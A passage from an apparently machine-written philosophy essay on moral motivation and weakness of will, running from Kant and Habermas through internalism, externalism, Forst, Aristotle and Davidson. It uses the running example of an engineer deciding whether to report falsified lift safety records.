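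Denis and Sensen warn in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics* that students' notes cannot by themselves establish Kant's views beyond doubt. The remark appears in more than one manuscript, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence, because thirteen of the known manuscripts, some of them now lost, go back to a single original, according to the reference work *Kant in the Classroom*. Little here depends on the lectures, though, because Kant made the point in print. He came to think that pure reason does move the will, but he said in the *Groundwork* and again in the second *Critique* that nobody can explain how.

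Scholars disagree about whether Kant already held in the 1770s that recognising the moral law produces the incentive to follow it. Several have read his lectures as saying only that people should train their natural feelings to agree with what reason demands. Walsh argues that he did hold this view. He points out that "moral feeling" can mean either the incentive itself or the *capacity* to be moved by a moral judgement, and he takes the passages about training to concern the capacity, which people have to cultivate before a judgement can move them. Kant still says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that everyone has this capacity by nature and has a duty to strengthen it.

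Kant could largely accept the suggestion that the engineer's conscience depends on a tendency that her reasons did not give her. He could agree that arguments don't create a person's receptiveness to moral reasons, and would deny only that her parents gave the engineer hers. The claim that reason can move the will unaided therefore means only that reason needs no further desire to supply the motive, though it may still need a great deal of practice.

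### The incorporation thesis

If people are free, how can an inclination defeat a principle that they have sincerely adopted? The American philosopher Henry Allison made this question central to the study of Kant in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990). He started from Kant's claim in the *Religion* that no incentive can determine a free will unless the person has taken it up into her maxim, which Allison called the incorporation thesis. As Viljanen (2019) quotes him, inclinations determine the will only when the agent takes them "as sufficient reasons for action".

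On this view, fear keeps the engineer quiet only if she treats it as a good enough reason to keep quiet. In doing so she acts on a principle, even if she never puts it into words. The thesis explains well why we can blame people for what they do out of fear or greed. It also applies to respect. However humbled the engineer feels, she still has to make the law her reason for acting.

But the thesis makes frailty hard to understand. If the engineer freely keeps quiet out of fear, she must have adopted a maxim that allows it. Yet Kant says that a frail person has taken the *good* into her maxim and fails only in following it. She seems either to have two contradictory maxims or never to have fully adopted the good one.

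Kant also cannot easily say that she is partly committed to morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, he held that a person is either wholly good or wholly evil, depending on whether the moral law governs the choice of all her other maxims.

Allison concludes that the frail person is deceiving herself. When the engineer says that she was too weak to report, she is describing a choice in flattering terms, because she has cast what Allison calls an "inner" vote for her own security. Her commitment to morality always had an exception in it. He softens this by allowing that she may be sincerely trying to become better. Even so, his conclusion is close to Hare's view that she never really judged that she ought to report, though Allison accepts that she made the judgement and denies that she was fully committed to acting on it.

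McCarty takes the opposite view, that people act on whichever incentive is strongest. The engineer may acknowledge the moral law's supreme authority and be moved by it, but her fear may be stronger. This fits Kant's talk of strength and weakness, and it doesn't imply that every weak person is lying to herself. Tizzard objects that it turns weakness into bad luck. To hold the engineer responsible for having too little moral feeling, McCarty has to say that she chose her character outside time, in what Kant called the noumenal world, and it is unclear what she could do about that choice now.

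Tizzard herself locates the failure in practical judgement, the activity of applying a general principle to the case at hand. She cites a remark in the *Religion* that there is still a "wide gap" between maxim and deed. The engineer may sincerely hold that she ought to report dangerous fraud, but the principle does not specify whether she should do it today or after one more conversation with her manager. Strong feeling makes the question harder to answer well. On Monday morning, with her manager in the next room, she can easily believe that next week would be more sensible.

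That is a very believable description of how people put things off, and it lets Kant treat frailty as the mildest failing without turning it into hypocrisy. But it leaves out the clearest cases of weakness of will, because Tizzard denies that a weak person could completely grasp the wrongness of what she is about to do and then be overpowered by a desire. If the engineer thinks "I should send this now, and waiting would be wrong" and closes her laptop, Tizzard has to say that something was missing from her judgement, and it isn't obvious what.

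### Did Kant think the will was omnipotent?

In *Justification and Application*, Habermas writes that Kant "confused the autonomous will with an omnipotent will". He adds that Kant had to move this will into an "intelligible" realm, beyond anything we can experience, to give reason complete control over it. Habermas himself holds that a will is autonomous if it lets itself be bound by insight even though it could choose otherwise.

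The charge that Kant thought the autonomous will was omnipotent is unfair as an account of his view of human beings. He wrote about frailty, defined virtue as strength against temptation, and left open whether the man threatened by the prince would tell the truth. Hegel made almost the opposite complaint, that Kant's morality never gets beyond a mere "ought" and has no power to make itself real.

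But Habermas can find support in the last part of the *Groundwork*. Kant says there that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. He also says that if people belonged only to the intelligible world, all their actions would conform to the law, and that what they call "ought" is what they necessarily will as members of that world. On this description, an autonomous will seems unable to act wrongly. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out a serious problem with this in 1888. If people are free only to the extent that they act rationally, then the colleague who signed the false records was not free when he signed them, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame him.

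Kant's later books largely repair this. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he distinguishes the will that gives the law (*Wille*) from the power of choice (*Willkür*), by which people adopt maxims and act on them. Because the lawgiving will performs no actions, only the power of choice can disobey the law, and it often does. In the *Religion* he traces moral evil to a free choice that is intelligible and outside time, so he can no longer have thought that reason always controlled the intelligible realm. Habermas's charge therefore has some force against the *Groundwork* of 1785 but much less against the books of the 1790s.

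Kant would still have objected to the words "although it could choose otherwise". He accepted that human beings can choose against the law, but he refused to define freedom by this possibility, which he calls an *inability*. Similarly, everyone who can add can also get a sum wrong, but we wouldn't mention mistakes to explain what the skill is. Kant's objection is about what makes a will free, and it doesn't show that he thought free people always choose well.

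A more important disagreement is over whether a person can always do her duty. Kant holds that she can, however frightened she is, because she ought to. His answer would be the same if the prince threatened the man with something far worse than hanging. For Habermas, good reasons have to outweigh a person's other motives, and sometimes they don't. Kant offers no evidence that everyone has enough strength for every occasion, and it is hard to imagine what such evidence could be. Habermas would have had a much stronger objection if he had accused Kant of assuming that the capacity for autonomy is always sufficient.

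But Habermas needs something like Kant's "can" himself. Suppose the engineer kept quiet on Monday because her fear outweighed her good reasons. If the heavier motive simply decided the matter, it is unclear in what sense she could have let herself be bound by her insight. And if she couldn't have, it is unclear why she should feel guilty, yet Habermas relies on her guilt as evidence that reasons affect the will. His definition says that someone who acts on her insight could have done otherwise, and he has to say the same of someone who fails to act on it.

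### Korsgaard's requirement

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a way to hold that moral reasons can motivate people while admitting that they often don't. She criticises an argument that goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. It starts from the plausible premise that a reason for doing something must be able to motivate the person who has it. The sceptic then observes that pure moral reasoning fails to motivate many people, and concludes that it gives them no reason to act.

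Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that the sceptic has misunderstood the plausible thought that reasons must be able to motivate us. They must be able to do so only *insofar as we are rational*. Coleman, in *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism*, a critical study of her proposal, restates the requirement as one that practical reasons need to motivate only agents who are appropriately rational. Rage, grief, exhaustion or illness can stop a person from responding to a reason she really has.

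Reasoning about facts can also fail to move people, and nobody finds that strange. An exhausted dispatcher might believe that nobody has inspected any lift in the north tower, know that lift 4 is in the north tower, and still send visitors up in lift 4. We don't think his failure to draw the conclusion makes the inference a bad one. The man with toothache who does not ring the dentist fails in a similar way. If he can be irrational about means and ends, the engineer can be irrational about what she owes the passengers.

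So when an argument leaves someone unmoved, either it gave her no reason or it did and she failed to respond to it rationally. To know which, we have to find out whether reason by itself requires anything of people beyond choosing effective means to what they already want. Korsgaard calls doubts about this *content scepticism*, and doubts about whether reason could move us *motivational scepticism*. She concludes that motivational scepticism has no independent force, because a sceptic who relies on it must already have assumed that reason by itself requires nothing more.

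The argument is strong against Hume's followers, but it only removes an objection to the idea that reason can move the will unaided. Kantians must still show that reason has moral content, which Hume's followers will not grant. The requirement also risks becoming empty, because it allows a Kantian to call anyone irrational if morality doesn't move them. The colleague who signed the false records may be calm, well organised and extremely good at getting what he wants. To call him irrational, we need some account of his mistake besides the fact that morality doesn't move him.

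Habermas can accept nearly all of this. He thinks that (U) shows which norms are justified, so he is not a content sceptic. His claim that moral insight has only weak force is about actual people, and Korsgaard makes no claim about how rational they are or how often they are rational. Other Kantians make stronger claims than Korsgaard. The German philosopher Rainer Forst, for instance, argues that morality must have its own motive, which people have simply by accepting a moral duty.

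### What autonomy needs

Autonomy requires that reason be able to move the will unaided. Suppose the engineer could never act on a moral reason unless she also happened to want something that reporting would bring her, such as her manager's downfall. Her actions would then depend on what she happened to want, and the law she recognises as her own could not move her by itself. Kant calls this heteronomy, government by something other than one's own reason.

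Kant's idea of autonomy does not require that reason always prevail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought that each person's self-governing reason gives decisive grounds for regarding everyone as equal in worth. This argument works only if autonomy is a capacity that people keep even when they fail to use it. If only those who always acted on their moral insight had autonomy, the engineer would have lost her claim to equal respect on Monday, and almost everyone else would have lost theirs too.

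Kant's idea of autonomy also doesn't depend on his view of moral worth. Someone who gives as much credit to a person who helps from kindness as to one who helps from duty can still think that both are able to act on moral reasons alone. A person can govern herself without accepting Kant's view of moral worth, though that view does explain what it looks like to exercise autonomy fully and gives people a reason to care about their motives as well as their conduct.

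Habermas can therefore keep self-legislation and say that insight is weak, as long as he means that other motives can defeat it. He could not keep self-legislation if he meant that people are always moved by some other desire and never by insight itself.

Kant was content for people to have some help in doing their duty. In the *Groundwork* he says that people have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness, because someone burdened by worries and unmet needs will be greatly tempted to do wrong. A less anxious engineer has the same moral reason to report as before and fewer motives not to. A rule that protects her from dismissal could help her in the same way. A cash reward is different because it gives her a new motive. If she would not have reported without it, she is an example of what Kant called impurity.

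She also would not have reported without the protection, but this doesn't show that the protection was her motive. She would not have reported without a working telephone either, and the telephone was not her motive.

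## Does sincerely accepting a moral duty already move a person?

If Kant is right that recognising a duty produces a motive to do it, the engineer must have felt some pull towards reporting, even on the Monday when she closed her laptop. Many philosophers who reject Kant's theory of the will agree with him about this. But the idea is hard to combine with two others that also look plausible:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
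2. Moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them.
3. Beliefs motivate people only together with desires that are independent of those beliefs.

If the engineer's judgement that she ought to report is a belief, then by the third claim it will move her only if she also has a suitable desire, perhaps to keep the passengers safe. That desire is independent of the belief, so she could have the belief without it. She would then make the judgement and feel no motivation at all, which the second claim rules out. So we can accept any two of the claims, but not all three.

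The third claim comes from Hume. His followers often defend it by comparing what people do when a belief or a desire fails to match the world. If the lifts are unsafe, the engineer should give up any belief that they are safe, but a desire for them to be safe gives her a reason to make them safe. Someone who had only beliefs would have no preference about how things should be.

Non-cognitivists give up the first claim. If a moral judgement is itself an attitude or a prescription, we can easily see how it could move people. But non-cognitivists have trouble with sentences like "If it is wrong to falsify records, it is wrong to get an apprentice to do it." Someone can say this without condemning anything, yet "wrong" seems to mean the same here as it does elsewhere.

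Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that externalists give up the second claim and hold that a moral judgement motivates only someone who has a relevant desire. Other philosophers give up the third claim. Some of them think certain beliefs can motivate by themselves, and some think moral judgements are a further kind of mental state, with features of both beliefs and desires.

Neuroscience has not settled whether the third claim is true. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, discusses research on how the brain realises mental states, including work on Tourette's syndrome. He concludes that this research would show at most that normal action requires a prior desire. Many opponents of Hume already accept this and deny only that the desire must come before the judgement. They think the engineer can come to want to report *because* she has judged that she ought to.

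Unlike non-cognitivists, Habermas can't give up the first claim. "Belief" may be the wrong word for what he thinks accepting a norm involves, but we can still raise the same puzzle by asking how accepting a claim to rightness could be enough to move anyone.

### Three views of the connection

Strong internalists accept the second claim without qualification, a view Eggers (2015) calls unconditional in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*. Bromwich (2013) formulates it as the claim that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will be motivated to do it. She adds that this leaves open whether the judgement is a belief.

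Strong internalism is called strong because it allows no exceptions, but the motivation it requires can be weak. An engineer who accepts a duty to report and wants to do so, but stays silent out of fear, is therefore not a counterexample. The view would be false only if someone could sincerely accept the duty and have no motivation at all to report. Hare's view is stronger, since it implies that an engineer who accepted the duty would report if she could.

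Conditional internalists say that the connection between moral judgement and motivation holds only under certain conditions. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith gives the best-known version in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to Smith, someone who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Korsgaard's requirement is similar but concerns reasons rather than judgements. Other conditional internalists require that the person be psychologically normal, which is a different condition because psychologically normal people can sometimes be irrational.

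Externalists hold that the connection between moral judgement and motivation is contingent. They accept that moral judgements usually motivate people, but explain this by saying that most people want to do what is right, typically because of their upbringing.

Strong internalists can easily explain the engineer who reports, while externalists can easily explain the one who shrugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the less puzzling moral motivation seems, the more puzzling its failures become. The two sides agree about what happens in nearly all ordinary cases, so they argue mostly about unusual people.

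### The amoralist

The American philosopher David Brink made the amoralist central to the case against internalism in the 1980s. He argued that we can easily imagine someone who knows what morality requires and doesn't care. We also take seriously the question "Why should I care about morality?", which we would find much stranger if nobody could accept a moral duty without already caring about it. *Motivação moral* (2022), a Portuguese survey of the dispute, observes that externalists are committed only to the possibility of such a person and don't have to produce an actual example.

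Internalists usually answer with Hare's suggestion that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. When he says that he ought to report, he means only that other people call this a duty. Brink replied that an amoralist may think other people are wrong about what morality requires. Suppose everyone else in the lift trade regards reporting a colleague as a betrayal, but the man who signed the false records has thought about it and concluded that reporting is a duty. He doesn't care about fulfilling that duty. When he calls reporting a duty, he can't be repeating the trade's opinion, because he rejects it.

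Smith defended internalism by comparing the amoralist with a woman blind from birth who can name colours reliably with the help of a machine. People disagree about whether she has the concept of red, and her accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that she is accurate. Similarly, the amoralist's skill with moral words doesn't show that he makes moral judgements.

Internalists and externalists can both describe the amoralist without contradiction. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tried to break this deadlock in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). She describes a man called Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution at no apparent risk to himself. He readily agrees that he is morally obliged to help, but says that such things have never concerned him. Svavarsdóttir thinks we should treat "he believes it and doesn't care" as one hypothesis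 among others, and judge it by how well it explains what he says and does. She puts the burden of proof on internalists who rule it out from the start because of a conviction about what moral judgements must be like.

This seems right, and it makes strong internalism hard to defend. Conditional internalism is easier to defend, because its supporters can agree that Patrick makes the judgement but call him irrational. Like Korsgaard, though, they still have to explain what is irrational about him apart from his indifference.

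### Caring about what is right

Smith also argues against externalism without appealing to unusual people. He starts from the fact that when a good, strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too.

Suppose the engineer thinks she ought to settle the matter inside the company, and wants to do so. A friend then convinces her that she ought to go to the regulator, and she comes to want that instead. An internalist will say that her new judgement brought a new motive with it. An externalist has to explain the change by a desire she had all along, which now favours going to the regulator. It can't be the desire to settle things internally, because she lost that one. Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

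If so, she wants to go to the regulator only because it is right, just as someone who wants to obey her doctor might take whichever pills he prescribes. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends, about fairness and about whether a child gets hurt. He calls it a fetish to care about these things only because they are right. Williams had made a similar complaint about a man who saves his drowning wife and needs to reflect that morality permits it.

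Svavarsdóttir answered that the desire to do right may explain how a person's motives change without being her only motive afterwards. It can lead the engineer to think hard about the passengers, and she may then come to care about them for their own sake. Similarly, a man might join a choir to please his wife and later come to enjoy singing.

There is also nothing wrong with wanting to do what is right as such. On Tuesday the engineer doesn't yet know what she ought to do, so it is natural for her to want to do whatever turns out to be right. The same desire can help when direct concern runs out. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel no warmth towards a rude patient and still look after him properly because she ought to.

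Smith's own view also seems open to his objection. He thinks that judging an act right is believing that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. A person who goes to the regulator because of a belief about her fully rational desires seems no warmer than one who goes because it is right. Smith can reply that the belief *causes* a direct concern for the passengers, but Svavarsdóttir defends externalism with the same answer. His argument gives externalists a good reason to deny that the desire to do right is all there is to a good character, but it doesn't give them a good reason to abandon externalism.

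### People who have stopped caring

Unlike Patrick, who never cared about morality, the people the American philosopher Michael Stocker described in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) used to care and stopped. One is a politician who was passionate about the suffering of others when he was young. He can still see how much good he could do, but he no longer feels like doing it. Stocker thought that tiredness, illness or despair could have this effect on anyone.

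Suppose the engineer reported false records twice earlier in her career. This winter she is severely depressed. She agrees that she ought to report the new ones, but neither this judgment nor anything else moves her to get out of bed.

She is a more serious problem for strong internalists than Patrick, because they can't plausibly say that she never understood the word "ought". They might say that she has stopped making the judgement, but nobody has to convince her again when she recovers in the spring. The much simpler explanation is that she held the judgement throughout and that it moves her again because she is well.

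Strong internalists can instead say that she still had some motivation in January, too faint for anyone to notice. Perhaps she did, and her distress at her own indifference might be a sign of it. But if they would say the same about any depressed person, whatever that person felt or did, they aren't relying on evidence about her.

Conditional internalists can accept Stocker's cases, as Smith does, because severe depression is the kind of condition they meant to exclude. They can also explain why the engineer's indifference looks like a symptom rather than a change of mind. Depression alone is therefore enough for me to give up strong internalism, even if amoralists like Patrick turned out to be impossible.

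### Brain damage and moral belief

The American philosopher and neuroscientist Adina Roskies thought she had found real people who make moral judgements without being motivated by them. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argues that internalists must either qualify their thesis until it is too weak to be interesting or defend a substantial claim that the evidence shows to be false.

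Roskies's evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. The best-known is a man called EVR. After surgeons removed a tumour in the 1970s, he still had a high IQ, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and was divorced twice. Later he did at least as well as healthy people on tests of social and moral reasoning. In another experiment, researchers showed patients like him emotionally charged pictures and measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which normally rises when people are emotionally aroused. The patients' skin conductance hardly changed. Roskies concluded that they knew what was right but that this knowledge no longer motivated them.

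The philosopher Michael Cholbi objects that patients with ventromedial frontal damage don't really have moral beliefs. He accepts that they understand moral concepts and reason well, but says they might be reasoning from mere suppositions. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers with an example. A patient might accept that *if* enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. But to conclude that selling people is wrong, as other people do, he also has to hold that enslaving them is wrong. Nobody has explained why this should count as a supposition in his case when the same view counts as a belief in other people.

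Cholbi also argues that people characteristically behave in line with their beliefs, and that the patients don't behave as if they have moral beliefs. Roskies replies that this begs the question by assuming internalism if it means that every moral believer must be motivated. If it means only that most are, the patients may be exceptions.

She is persuasive about the patients' beliefs, but less so about their lack of motivation. She mentions that the philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine think the patients may be motivated after all, and I think this is the most serious objection. A patient's skin response to a picture is weak evidence of whether he wants to keep a promise. He may want to keep it but get distracted, which would make him just as unreliable.

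The patients also make very bad decisions about their own interests. In a gambling experiment, some of them kept choosing cards from the losing decks after working out which decks were losing. If their injury disconnects judgement from conduct, it seems to do so for pragmatic judgements as well as moral ones, so it is poor evidence that moral judgements are especially weak.

Externalists also often cite psychopaths, who are a difficult example for another reason. Roskies says they seem unable to tell moral rules from mere conventions, which suggests they may lack the concepts needed to make a moral judgement. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues cast doubt on this inability in 2012 by finding that offenders with high overall psychopathy scores could tell the two kinds of wrongdoing apart about as well as other offenders.

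In Roskies's model, the brain area damaged in the patients she discusses is needed to learn moral concepts but not to keep them. She compares these patients with people with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories but still remember their childhoods. Research she cites found that people who suffer ventromedial damage very early in life never learn moral concepts properly. If her model is right, people may have to be moved by moral considerations to learn what they are, but can still make moral judgements after those considerations stop moving them. This would refute strong internalism, but it would also mean that moral judgement and motivation are more closely connected than most externalists suppose.

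### A connection within a community

The American philosopher Jon Tresan proposed that the necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation is found at the level of a whole community. According to his *communal internalism*, a community's beliefs count as *moral* only if they are generally connected with motivation in that community. Any particular member can still make a moral judgement without being moved by it.

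Money works in a similar way. A printed piece of paper is money only if people generally accept it in exchange for things. It is still money if one shopkeeper refuses it, but it would not be if nobody had ever accepted it.

Suppose an anthropologist meets people who call some actions "drell". They argue about which actions are drell, and they apply the word to roughly the things we call wrong. But none of them has ever avoided an action because it was drell, felt bad about doing it, or blamed anyone else for it. It would be a mistake to translate "drell" as "wrong". She might still translate another community's word as "wrong" if its members blame people and feel guilty for the actions it describes, even if a few of them are as indifferent as Patrick.

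Tresan can therefore keep all the plausible parts of the original puzzle. The engineer's judgement is a belief, and it may need a separate desire to move her. But it is a *moral* belief only because she belongs to a community in which such beliefs generally move people. Non-cognitivists can no longer infer from the necessary link between moral judgements and motivation that these judgements can't be beliefs, since communal internalism explains that link without assuming that each judgement contains a motive.

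Communal internalism leaves it unclear how many people have to be motivated, or how recently. If an epidemic of depression left everyone on Earth indifferent for a month, it would be odd to say that they had stopped making moral judgements, so the community's past presumably counts. An internalist may also complain that the view is just externalism with an added remark about what "moral" means. The complaint is partly right, because communal internalism doesn't explain why the engineer's judgement should move *her*. I still think the view is plausible, because it lets us believe Patrick without supposing that morality could have existed in a world where everyone was like him.

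### Forst on what people owe each other

All of these philosophers ask whether accepting a duty moves people. Forst, who studied under Habermas, also asks what *kind* of motive it could give them if they are to be acting morally. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), he argues that everyone has a right to be given reasons for actions that affect them in morally relevant ways. Others have a duty to give reasons that meet two criteria:

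- **Reciprocity.** No one may make a claim that he denies to others, or simply assume that they share his values and interests.
- **Generality.** No one may ignore the objections of anybody who is affected.

If the engineer's manager says the passengers would really prefer cheap rents to inspected lifts, he violates reciprocity by attributing to them an interest that suits him.

Forst is an internalist about motivation. He thinks a practically reasonable person who sees that nobody could reasonably reject a duty thereby forms the intention to act on it. Someone who does the same thing out of fear of society or God does what morality requires, but doesn't act morally in the full sense.

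Forst rejects Williams's internalism about *reasons*, which ties a person's reasons to the motives he already has. Williams discussed a man who is brutal to his wife and has no motive that would lead him to treat her better. Williams thought we could call this man cruel but could not truly say that he has a reason to change. Forst replies that he does have a reason, because he could not justify his conduct to her in terms that satisfy reciprocity and generality. The man may be perfectly rational in pursuing what he wants, but he is still unreasonable. When we criticise him morally, we treat him as someone who can answer for what he does, rather than as something to explain, as we would if we only searched his desires for one that might make him nicer.

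Forst adds that Williams's theory doesn't explain much, because Williams allowed imagination and conversation to change a person's motives in ways that nobody can specify in advance. We can then describe almost any new insight as having grown out of a person's earlier motives, so the claim that every insight must do so adds nothing. This is a good objection, but Hume's followers can reply that if two people hear the same argument and only one is moved, something must explain the difference, and an earlier desire is an obvious candidate.

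Forst's distinctive view is that any answer to the question "Why be moral at all?" that appeals to something outside morality is a mistake, because "no nonmoral motives can motivate morality". Suppose the engineer reports because honesty is part of a good life for her. She would then seem to owe the duty mainly to herself, and it might lapse if she changed her idea of a good life. But she owes it to the passengers, who have no interest in her self-realisation.

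Forst answers that a moral person has what he calls a second-order practical insight. A first-order insight is about which norms or actions people can justify. The second-order insight is that she owes people justification at all, and that she needs no further reason to give it. Forst adapts this idea from the German philosopher Dieter Henrich's reading of Kant, on which seeing what is good, approving of it and finding oneself bound by it are a single act. But Forst thinks the obligation comes from other people rather than, as Kant thought, from the dignity of a person's own rational nature.

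He compares this insight with what Ludwig Wittgenstein called an "attitude toward a soul". When the engineer sees a two-year-old get into lift 4, seeing the child as a human being already means seeing someone she might have to answer to. She doesn't first classify the child as human and then work out from a principle that humans matter.

### Forst against Habermas

Habermas distinguishes the "must" in the rules of argument from the "must" in a justified norm. Forst agrees that they are different, but thinks Habermas leaves a gap between them. The engineer's manager might be very good at working out which norms satisfy (U), and regard this as a skill like playing chess. He would know how to justify his conduct without knowing that he *had* to. Without insight into this duty, Forst says, the principle of justification would be "left hanging in the air".

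Forst worries that Habermas relies on the wrong kind of motive to connect moral insight with action. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas wrote that a judgement about morality as a whole is an ethical one, by which he meant that it concerns who we want to be. It expresses an interest in continuing to live as people who treat each other as free and equal. Forst doesn't deny that people have this interest, but he thinks it can't be the basis of morality, because we owe it to others to treat them as equals whether or not we want to be people who do so.

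Lamas and Dias (2025) relate the disagreement to two conceptions of reason. On their account, Habermas thinks that grounding valid norms requires replacing practical reason with communicative reason, the kind people use to reach an understanding with each other. Forst keeps practical reason, and says it is properly practical only if it directs the will as well as justifying actions.

Habermas's best reply is that an insight into the duty to justify is still an insight. If the engineer can accept that she ought to report and still not do it, she can also accept that she owes the passengers an answer and not give them one. It is hard to see why the second-order judgement should move her any more than the first. Forst would say that acknowledging someone, in his sense, already means taking a practical attitude towards them, so it is more than another judgement. But then he has built the willingness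 to act into the meaning of "acknowledge", and he still has to explain why so many people who plainly knew that others were human didn't acknowledge them. Slave owners, for example, gave their slaves orders and punished them for disobedience, so they can hardly have thought that the slaves were machines.

Forst also moves closer to Habermas by qualifying his claims in several ways, all of which Habermas could accept. He says that insight motivates people *provided that* they are practically reasonable, and he counts a readiness to act on justified reasons as part of practical reason. That makes him a conditional internalist, so he need not predict what the engineer will do on Monday. In a note, he explains that the second-order insight concerns people's general understanding of themselves, not their motivation to follow norms in particular situations. He also says that people must be properly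 socialised to see the point of morality, and that moral insight is blind without a sensitivity to how people suffer.

Abizadeh (2007), in *On the philosophy/rhetoric binaries*, argues that Habermas's theory is open to the charge of motivational impotence because he implicitly contrasts rational discourse with the rhetorical and emotional side of language. A mother who tells a meeting how long she was stuck in lift 4 with a crying child gives everyone a reason to want inspections, and she may move them with the same words. If we remove whatever made her account moving before we ask how well reasons can motivate people, we will naturally find that they motivate very little. Habermas could answer that a speaker can also move a meeting with a lie, so he has to distinguish the force of a reason from the effect of a speech. But this doesn't show that the two are separate whenever she is telling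 the truth.

Forst's objection about the wrong kind of motive is harder to answer. Habermas could say that the interest in a moral form of life explains why people keep morality going, but needn't be anyone's reason for a particular act. A city may build a hospital because it wants a healthy workforce, and the nurses can still treat patients for the patients' sake. This is a good reply about motives. But suppose the manager has no wish to live among people who treat each other as equals. Habermas would surely say that the manager still owes the passengers safe lifts, so the duty can't depend on that interest. I think Forst is right that the duty needs a ground of its own, and Habermas is right that seeing this ground may not be enough to move anyone.

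### Is Habermas an internalist?

Strong internalists claim that moral judgements *always* motivate, whereas Habermas claims that they motivate *weakly*. The two claims are compatible, but Habermas does not need the first, and the severely depressed engineer is a good reason not to make it. Habermas's evidence that reasons affect the will is the bad conscience, which some people never acquire and others temporarily lose through illness.

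Habermas could be an externalist if he meant only that other motives can defeat moral insight, since externalists believe that too. But externalists also hold that the motivation must always come from a separate desire, and Habermas can't accept that without giving up self-legislation. The weak-force thesis therefore fits best with a conditional internalism, in which accepting a duty moves a person if she has a working conscience. Smith would call a person irrational if she didn't meet his condition, but Habermas can instead say that something went wrong in her upbringing.

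An externalist may reply that a conscience is a separate disposition, so Habermas has conceded the argument. The externalist is right if the engineer's conscience gives her an aim of her own, such as avoiding guilt. But if it enables her to respond to the passengers' danger, then the danger is what moves her, and her conscience is more like an ability to perceive than a desire.

Suppose someone offers her a pill that would stop her feeling guilty about keeping quiet. If she only wanted to avoid guilt, she should take it and forget about the regulator. If she refuses because the lifts would still be uninspected, she was not trying to avoid guilt. An externalist can still say that she wanted the passengers to be safe, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish this desire from responding to the reason for reporting.

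## How can a person act against a judgement they still hold?

The conditional internalism that fits Habermas's theory explains why the engineer, who has a working conscience, feels some pull towards reporting. It doesn't explain how she could feel that pull, still think reporting is best, and freely keep quiet. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nobody does this.

### Socrates and Aristotle on knowledge

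Socrates considers people who say that they knew what was best but that pleasure "overcame" them. He assumes for the sake of argument that pleasure is the only good. Their excuse then becomes that they knowingly chose the worse option because the good in it overcame them. Socrates finds this ridiculous, since by their own account the option had too little good in it to justify the choice. He concludes that they must have misjudged the amount. Nearby pleasures, he says, look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and people need an art of measurement to correct for the distance.

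On this account, the engineer made a mistake on Monday. She gave too much weight to a quiet week and too little to an accident that seemed far away, and she would have reported if she had weighed both correctly. This describes many people fairly well, but it assumes that she was comparing two amounts of the same thing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise a similar argument in Plato's *Meno*, that bad things make people miserable and nobody would do what they believed would make them miserable. But the engineer may expect reporting to make her miserable and still think that she ought to do it. Plato later divided the soul into parts that can pull against each other, like the horses of a chariot.

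In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' denial that anyone acts against what they judge best plainly conflicts with how people seem to behave. He answers that someone can have knowledge without using it, as people do when they are asleep, mad or drunk. A drunk man can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles without taking in what they mean. Aristotle thinks that strong desire or anger affects people in much the same way, so a weak-willed person's saying "I know I shouldn't" is little evidence that they are using that knowledge.

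Aristotle also says that to act on a general principle, a person has to combine it with a particular fact. The engineer accepts that anyone who finds false safety records ought to report them, and the records in front of her are false. If she puts the two together, she will report them. But strong feeling can keep the particular fact out of her mind, so that she sees only a friend's paperwork. Aristotle admits that this makes Socrates partly right, because she doesn't act against knowledge that she is fully using.

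His answer works well for people who act in a rush, but less well for someone who has thought about the matter for weeks, and it has the same gap as Tizzard's account of frailty in Kant. *Weakness of Will* quotes the English philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert that had exactly one for each diner, without snatching or losing control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. If the engineer closes her laptop that calmly, it is hard to believe that she resembles a drunk reciting Empedocles.

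### Davidson's two judgements

Davidson wanted to make room for the calm case. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), he blamed the puzzle on two principles that most people find plausible:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, she will intentionally do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
- **P2.** If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

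Suppose the engineer judges it better to report than to keep quiet. By P2 she wants to report more, and by P1 she will report if she intentionally does either. P1 and P2 therefore imply that nobody could intentionally do what they judged worse while believing themselves free to do better. Yet Davidson was "absolutely certain" that people do act against their better judgement.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish judgements that are relative to reasons from unconditional ones. The engineer can judge that reporting is better in light of the danger to passengers, and that silence is better in light of her need for a salary. These judgements don't contradict each other, because each relates an option to only one consideration. She can then judge that reporting is better in light of everything she thinks relevant. Davidson argued that even this judgement is relative to a set of reasons, and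 so differs from the unconditional judgement "reporting is better". Similarly, a detective may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without having concluded that Mustard did it.

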